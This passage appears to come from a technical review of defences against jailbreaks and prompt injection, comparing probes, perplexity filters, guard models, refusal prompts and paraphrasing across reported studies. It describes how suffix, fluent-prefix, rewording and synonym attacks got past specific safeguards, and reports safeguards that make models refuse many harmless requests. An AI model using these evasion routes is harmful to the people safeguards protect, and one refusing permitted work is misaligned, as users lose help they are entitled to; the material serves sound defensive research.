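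When Park and colleagues tested the probe on a different kind of system prompt, AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.890. They suggest the probe may have learned features of the original family of prompts. The flat profile across layers is therefore weak evidence that layer 4 represents anything about the model's upcoming response.

### Accuracy that rises with depth

Other studies find that accuracy clearly rises with depth. In *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a linear probe for harmfulness was 76% accurate in the shallow layers and 93% accurate in later ones. The researchers trained it on 3,600 examples from a collection of jailbreak prompts and tested it on 400 more. They conclude that early layers capture limited semantic information. But the 76% could also come from words alone, and without a text classifier for comparison, we can't tell how much of the rise to 93% reflects meaning.

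Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector follows the signal for harm through all the layers. They found that the signal's depth varies with the type of prompt. In models with 32 to 36 layers, it appeared at around layer 7 for jailbreaks and around layer 19 for prompts about social stereotypes. This may be because jailbreaks often have conspicuous wording, while a stereotype can consist entirely of ordinary words.

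Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) provide the best demonstration in *GUARD-SLM*, because a single study produced both patterns. They trained a classifier on the last token's state at each layer of three 32-layer models. The training data contained 52,000 harmless prompts, 32,490 plainly worded malicious ones and 9,830 jailbreaks of nine kinds. The table shows the percentage of attacks each classifier caught, with layers counted from zero. AutoDAN automatically refines jailbreak prompts written by people.

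| Layer | Plain requests, Llama 2 7B | Plain requests, Vicuna 7B | Plain requests, Mistral 7B | AutoDAN jailbreaks, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 100 |
| 4 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| 8 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 100 |
| 16 | 99.5 | 91.0 | 97.5 | 100 |
| 31 | 99.5 | 88.5 | 98.5 | 100 |

Recall on plain requests from HarmBench rose steeply over the first half of the model. Recall on AutoDAN jailbreaks was 100% from the first layer, and recall on seven of the other eight kinds of jailbreak was at least 99.5% at every layer.

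A disguise meant to hide a request can thus make the request easier to detect. The training data contained jailbreaks made by the same nine methods, which tend to leave recognisable text around the request. The classifier can detect that text at the first layer without information about what the request is for. A plain request has no such text around it, so the classifier has to rely on its content. Mia and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are visible at every layer, but their test doesn't show that a first-layer classifier would detect a new kind of disguise.

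The deeper classifiers did far better on plain requests than the harm probes that missed most unfamiliar malicious prompts at every depth, possibly in part because the classifiers' training set was larger and more varied. But Mia and colleagues don't give false-positive rates by layer, so it isn't clear how many harmless prompts the classifiers would also have flagged.

### How test data can produce both patterns

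Whether accuracy rises with depth depends partly on how well wording alone separates attacks from harmless prompts. If every attack contains phrases that never occur in the harmless prompts, accuracy can already be close to 100% at the first layer, which leaves little room for improvement at deeper layers. First-layer accuracy is lower when attacks and harmless prompts share their vocabulary, and a deeper layer can then show an advantage.

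Two comparisons support this explanation because they hold the model constant. In Qwen3-4B, replacing ordinary harmless questions with ones that sound like attacks lowered AUROC at layer 1 from 1.00 to 0.888. Mia and colleagues kept the same classifiers and changed only the attacks, and recall at layer 0 of Llama 2 7B was 53% on one set of attacks and 100% on another.

Equal detection accuracy across layers doesn't prove that early layers hold as much information about a text's purpose as late ones. If accuracy rises with depth, the cause may be that deeper layers combine words better, which may be enough to detect many plain requests without any information about purpose.

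### Shortcuts in tests on agents

Detectors can also use shortcuts other than wording. Dong and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates applications such as banking and email. Across eight models, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 on applications, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training.

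The best layer for detecting prompt injection varied widely between models. It was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, layer 7 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B, layer 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B, layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2, and later in the other four models. The researchers chose these layers by their scores on the test data, so the scores are slightly optimistic. Even so, the result for Qwen3.5-9B appears to be strong evidence that prompt injection can be detected in the early layers.

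Kale and Vishwanath found that a detector can pass this kind of test without using the model. They gave a simple classifier seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three describing the length of the prompt and the tool results, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the text longer. Both patterns appear in the training and test data, so holding out some applications doesn't expose the shortcut.

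To remove it, they compared each attack with three harmless cases from the same moment of the same task. A clean twin leaves out the injected text. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. The third case contains an ordinary instruction to a person, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table gives the median percentage flagged over six models, in applications that the probes had seen during training:

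| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Attacks without special formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80 | 98 | 90 | 98 |
| With clean twins and look-alikes added | 17 | 11 | 33 | 96 |

The standard probes partly detected the injection, ranking attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87. But they also responded to the point in the conversation and to anything formatted like an attack. The added training examples removed most of the false alarms, even for harmless instructions, which neither probe had seen in training. The second probe also used a slightly different classifier, but changing the classifier alone left most of the false alarms.

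Each addition corrected a different fault. In a separate comparison, adding only clean twins cut false alarms on them from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut that rate to 12%. The probe can therefore still use an attack's distinctive formatting when only the context is matched, and its position when only the formatting is matched.

The improvement carried over only partly to new applications. The retrained probes flagged 6% of clean twins there but caught only 58% of attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probes. The retrained probes still ranked these attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probes did, so part of the loss came from lower scores overall.

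The probes scored close to 1.0 at most layers on held-out parts of their own training data, so these scores were almost no help in choosing a layer. Kale and Vishwanath therefore took the layers that scored within 0.005 of the best and used the one closest to the middle of the model. Detectors of harm can also learn the wrong distinction. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that an early-layer probe separated two collections of harmless prompts better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

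### Using a signal that the model does not act on

A probe can detect a prompt injection from a model's hidden states even when the model follows the injection, which can be useful for defence. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections until they succeeded against an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. Their existing probe still detected these attacks with an AUROC of 0.999.

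When the probe's score was high, the system inserted a short passage at the start of the model's reasoning, directing it to resist injected instructions. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this cut the share of successful attacks from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero in Qwen3.5-27B.

A false alarm does less harm here than with a filter that blocks text, because the agent can continue its task. But if the probe responds to the position or formatting of a tool result, the system will often insert the passage during ordinary work, and it may miss an injection that appears at an unusual point.

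## Seven safeguards tested on plain and rewritten requests

Researchers usually test each kind of safeguard on its own set of prompts, which makes it hard to compare a text filter with a probe on a hidden layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran seven safeguards on the same 100 harmful requests, first worded plainly and then disguised in several ways. The requests come from JailbreakBench, a public collection that also contains matching harmless requests.

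The main target was Vicuna 7B, an open chatbot from 2023 that refuses most plain harmful requests but often answers disguised ones. The second target, Llama 2 7B, refuses much more readily. Both models have 32 layers.

### What the safeguards read

Five of the seven can block a message:

- The likelihood filter measures how improbable the text is, in stretches of 16 tokens.
- The token statistic measures how odd the tokens look, without using a model.
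- The early probe reads the target model's hidden states at layer 8 of 32.
- The middle probe reads them at layer 16 of 32.
- The guard model, which has 8 billion parameters, classifies both the request and the target's answer as safe or unsafe.

The other two change what the target model receives. The refusal prompt is a fixed system prompt that makes the model more likely to refuse. The perturbation vote makes four copies of the user's prompt, changes about 10% of the characters in each, and collects a response to each copy. It returns a refusal if most of the responses are refusals, and an answer otherwise.

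### Perplexity

The likelihood filter relies on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where P is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. "What is Dana's salary?" has a low perplexity because it is an ordinary sentence. A string of random word pieces has a very high one.

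Averaging over a whole message can hide a short stretch of nonsense. Suppose a message has 80 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/10 each and 20 consecutive nonsense tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each. The whole message has a perplexity of only about 40, but a window of 16 tokens inside the nonsense has a perplexity of 10,000. Filters that check the text window by window can therefore catch nonsense that a whole-message average would miss.

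These filters became popular as a defense against jailbreaks in which a program appends nonsense tokens to a harmful request to stop the model from refusing. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested the filters on such suffixes in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plain harmful requests, so that none of them would trigger the filter. Across five models, at most 1% of the prompts with suffixes got through. But the filters also flagged 6–9% of ordinary instructions on average, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a filter that discards every message it flags.

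### Block rates for three versions of each request

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each request in plain wording, with a fixed nonsense suffix, and as part of a fluent prompt. In the fluent prompts, ordinary sentences come before the request, and the request itself stays the same. An automated search looked for opening sentences that would get past each safeguard. The table gives the percentage of prompts each safeguard blocked:

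| Safeguard | Vicuna 7B: plain | Suffix | Fluent | Llama 2 7B: plain | Suffix | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Token statistic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early probe (layer 8 of 32) | 21 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle probe (layer 16 of 32) | 89 | 22 | 0 | 94 | 93 | 49 |
| Guard model | 98 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

The likelihood filter blocks every suffix and nothing else because it detects nonsense, not harm. Later studies of fluent jailbreaks found the same weakness. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. A perplexity check flagged none of them in 3,000 tests at five thresholds. The prompts were at least as predictable as harmless text, so a threshold low enough to catch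 them would also have blocked most harmless messages. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) likewise found that a perplexity filter was the strongest defence it tested against optimized suffixes but was useless against prompts written by a language model.

On plain requests, the middle probe blocked about four times as many requests as the early probe in Vicuna and twice as many in Llama 2. This fits the view that harm is easier to read at layer 16 than at layer 8. Neither probe blocked any of the fluent prompts for Vicuna, although those prompts still contained every word of the original request. A keyword filter with the right word on its list would have blocked them. The failure shows that extra text before a request can change a probe's score enough that the probe misses the request, but it is little evidence about synonyms or paraphrases.

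The zeros also reflect the strength of the search, which targeted a known safeguard and could check each candidate prompt against it. A zero means that the search found a way past the safeguard for all 100 requests. The probes would probably catch more prompts from people who add context without trying to evade anything.

The middle probe added almost no protection to Llama 2, despite its 49% block rate. The blocked prompts were for requests where the search had found nothing that could pass the probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed examined 48 such requests and found that, with no safeguard, the search had obtained a harmful answer to only one. Llama 2 was already refusing the others. A safeguard can thus have a high block rate because it stops prompts that would have failed anyway.

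### What the early and middle probes detect

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked whether the probes had learned a shortcut, as other harm classifiers had, by testing how well each probe's score separated two collections of harmless text. A probe that detects only harm should have an AUROC close to 0.5 on this test.

| What the probe's score had to separate | Early probe (layer 8 of 32) | Middle probe (layer 16 of 32) |
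|---|---|---|
| Harmful from harmless requests in JailbreakBench | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| Two collections of harmless text | 0.866 | 0.792 |

The early probe was better at telling the two harmless collections apart than at detecting harm, and Alotaibi and Ahmed call it substantially a topic detector. Its score of 0.643 on harm is still better than guessing, and JailbreakBench is a fairly hard test because its harmless requests were designed as counterparts to the harmful ones.

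The middle probe was much better at detecting harm, but its score of 0.792 on the harmless collections shows that it also responded strongly to the source of a text. As a result, the threshold that Alotaibi and Ahmed had set to block about 1% of ordinary instructions blocked 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests. The early probe blocked 7% of them.

These results support part of the claim that early layers hold less information about a request's purpose than later ones. They come from linear probes on one early layer and one middle layer of a single model. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests with carefully matched vocabulary might have found more of this information at layer 8.

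### Rewriting the request itself

The fluent prompts left the request unchanged, so they didn't test the effect of rewording it. In a second test, Alotaibi and Ahmed had a language model rewrite the request itself. The rewritten requests are much closer to the paraphrases and reframings that a safeguard for the staff chatbot would have to recognise.

Here they measured attack success, the share of attempts in which the target gave a harmful answer. An automated grader judged the answers. The results for Vicuna, in percent, are averages over three runs:

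| Safeguard | Success when added sentences precede the request | Success when the request is rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 22 |
| Likelihood filter | 72 | 24 |
| Token statistic | 74 | 24 |
| Early probe (layer 8 of 32) | 75 | 21 |
| Middle probe (layer 16 of 32) | 73 | 21 |
| Perturbation vote | 65 | 19 |
| Refusal prompt | 75 | 7 |
| Guard model | 3 | 19 |

Success against the guard model rose from 3% to 19%, while success against every other safeguard fell. The second test tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts per request, which probably explains the falls but can't explain the rise for the guard model. The grader's errors were too small to explain that rise either.

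Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard model detected the added sentences as a jailbreak attempt but classified the rewritten requests as harmless. In the first test, however, it may simply have detected a familiar harmful request at the end of a longer prompt. The fluent prompts contained the original requests word for word, and the guard model blocked 98% of those requests even without any added text. The second test removed that familiar wording.

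The guard model's 19% is also close to the 22% for no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that about 81% of attempts failed against the guard model, but 78% failed without it. Someone who kept rewriting a request was therefore only slightly less likely to succeed with the guard model in place, even though it also checked the target's answers. The search adapted to each safeguard separately, so the two figures come from different prompts and don't show that the guard model would let through nearly every rewritten request.

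The refusal prompt shows the opposite pattern. It did nothing against the fluent prompts but cut attack success by about two-thirds on rewritten requests. Ranking the safeguards by either test alone would therefore be misleading.

### How guard models respond to wording

Other evidence suggests that guard models react to wording even when nobody is trying to evade them. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models on paraphrased chatbot answers. Each model scored an answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). One gave 0.98 to the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" but only 0.41 to another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", possibly because of the word "unsafe".

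When a guard model had confidently classified an answer as unsafe, at least one paraphrase changed the label to safe in 36–75% of cases. For answers confidently classified as safe, a paraphrase changed the label in less than 1% of cases. Each answer had several paraphrases, so these rates overstate the chance that a single one would change the label. The test covered only answers, and a guard model might be more or less stable on requests.

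Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give similar scores to all paraphrases of the same answer. Averaged over three levels of confidence, the share of answers whose label changed fell from 45% to 25% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 28% to 9% for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B. Accuracy on a standard safety test rose by about 2 points for both models.

The gains carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal language. Labels changed less often than before for answers rated confidently unsafe, but more often for those rated confidently safe, where the rate rose from 6% to 10% in Llama Guard and from 19% to 27% in Granite Guardian. Training on paraphrases can make a guard model more consistent without making it independent of style.

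Synonyms seem to be a smaller problem for systems with several layers of defence. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that first compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and then passes it to further checks. Its developers took 1,440 jailbreak prompts and replaced words in each with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until it was no longer similar enough to the stored prompts to be caught. Of these prompts, 232 (16.1%) got past the comparison, 48 also got past the next check, and 20 (1.4%) led to a harmful answer.

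That is fewer than the 4.9% that succeeded in their original wording, perhaps because the substitutions damaged whatever had made the prompts effective. But the substitutions were meant only to get past the comparison with known jailbreaks. Someone who reworded a prompt to get past the whole system might do better, as happened with the guard model in the tests on Vicuna.

### The cost in harmless requests

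Alotaibi and Ahmed also counted how many harmless requests went unanswered, whether a safeguard blocked them or Vicuna refused them. They used the 100 matching requests from JailbreakBench and 400 from OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous:

| Safeguard | JailbreakBench, refused | OR-Bench, refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
| Token statistic | 8% | 16% |
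| Early probe (layer 8 of 32) | 15% | 17% |
| Perturbation vote | 20% | 31% |
| Middle probe (layer 16 of 32) | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal prompt | 39% | 86% |
| All seven together | 83% | 99.5% |

Vicuna refused some harmless requests even without a safeguard, so each safeguard's effect on harmless requests is the difference from the first row. The likelihood filter had no effect on them here because none contained nonsense. The refusal prompt blocks no messages, so its effect comes entirely from Vicuna refusing harmless requests it would otherwise have answered.

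Running all seven safeguards together stopped few additional attacks and made Vicuna refuse many more harmless requests. Against the fluent prompts, the combination lowered attack success to 2%, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, but refusals on JailbreakBench's harmless requests rose from 26% to 83%. Of the 83 refused requests, 23 were ones that no single safeguard had caused Vicuna to refuse. This is probably because the safeguards interact. For example, the refusal prompt makes each of the perturbation vote's four responses more likely to be a refusal.

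The combination was also weaker than separate tests would suggest. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks, compared with the 47% expected from counting the requests on which all six had failed separately. A developer therefore has to test the complete system, because separate results can make it look safer and less restrictive than it is.

These exact rates probably don't apply to current products. Both targets are small models from 2023, all the harmful requests come from one benchmark, and every conversation is a single message. Llama 2 refused half of JailbreakBench's harmless requests with no safeguard and all of them with all seven.

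In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) found combinations of defences with much smaller drawbacks for newer models. They first measured how much each of 15 defences reduced the success of 19 attacks against two older models. The average reduction was 19% for a perplexity filter and 80% for a guard model called WildGuard when it checked the requests. In a separate test on three newer models, both defences lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 9–10% on an automated measure.

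One recommended combination used two guard models on the request and two on the answer. It reduced attack success by 92% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while rejecting 8.0% and 7.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Most of the difference from the 83% refusal rate on Vicuna probably comes from the choice of safeguards, since this combination changes neither the system prompt nor the user's text. But Luo and Han selected attacks for their success against undefended models, not for their ability to defeat particular defences. The reductions would probably be smaller if an attacker rewrote each request until it passed the guard models.

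### Rewording as a defence

A defender can also use rewording. A language model paraphrases each incoming message, and the chatbot receives only the paraphrase. The paraphrase should keep the meaning of an honest request but lose anything that depends on exact tokens, such as a nonsense suffix.

Jain and colleagues tested this in 2023, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the paraphrases. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, in percent:

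| Target model | Plain request | Request with suffix | Request with suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Guanaco 7B | 31 | 96 | 33 |
| Alpaca 7B | 95 | 96 | 88 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all the effect of the suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco. It left a plain harmful request, so the result depended on whether the target model would refuse it. Alpaca rarely refused anything, so paraphrasing barely helped. The small improvement came from the paraphraser, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes apologized instead of paraphrasing when it detected a harmful request.

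Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by about 10–15%. Some of this loss may have been avoidable, since GPT-3.5 Turbo occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it.

Jain and colleagues tested a milder method that randomly splits the input into smaller pieces than the tokenizer normally would, changing the tokens but not the letters. At the best setting, attack success with the suffix fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna, but success for plain harmful requests rose from 6% to 11%. Models can usually rebuild words from unusual pieces, so they can still process the request. The rise suggests that splitting may make a model less likely to refuse a request it can still interpret.

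Suffixes are the easiest case for these defences, because a suffix adds nothing to the prompt's meaning. Pratap and colleagues tested paraphrasing on fluent jailbreaks, where the meaning itself is harmful. Their defence made seven rewrites of each prompt, by paraphrasing, summarising or similar changes, and took a majority vote over the responses. Average attack success across the six models rose from 13.3% without the defence to 16.0% with it. Four of the models refused every prompt when undefended, so the average depends almost entirely on Phi-4, where success rose from 24% to 32%, and Granite 4.1, where it rose from 56% to 62.5%.

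The defended test used twice as many prompts per model as the undefended one, so the increases may not be real. It is safer to conclude that paraphrasing gave no visible protection. Pratap and colleagues predicted this before they looked at the data, reasoning that a harmful request is still harmful when it is reworded without changing its meaning.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026) found in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* that paraphrasing cut attack success from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral 7B, attacks succeeded 60% of the time with paraphrasing and 50% without it. Each figure comes from only 20 prompts, half using disguised spelling or code and half using role-play, so the difference on Mistral is two prompts.

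The large improvement on Llama is also uncertain. The scoring program counted an answer as harmful unless it was very short or contained a phrase from a list of refusals, and it missed refusals typed with curly apostrophes. Llama 3.1 8B produced 49 such refusals in the wider study. The program also counted as harmful many answers in which the model had failed to decode the request. Some of the 45% may therefore not have been successful attacks.

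One advantage of paraphrasing over guard models is that it doesn't have to refuse anything. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) examined why agents failed at their tasks under several defences against prompt injection. With paraphrasing, none of the failures in three models was a refusal. With the guard model Llama Guard 4, 63–91% of failures were refusals.

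In the staff chatbot, a paraphraser could remove a nonsense suffix from "What is Dana's salary?", leaving a plain question that the model or another safeguard could refuse. It could also correct "sallary" before a keyword filter checks the message. But if a user asks for help with a draft budget, a faithful paraphrase is still a request for that help. To turn it into a question about Dana's pay, the paraphraser would have to recognise what the user wants, and a model that can do that could block the request directly.
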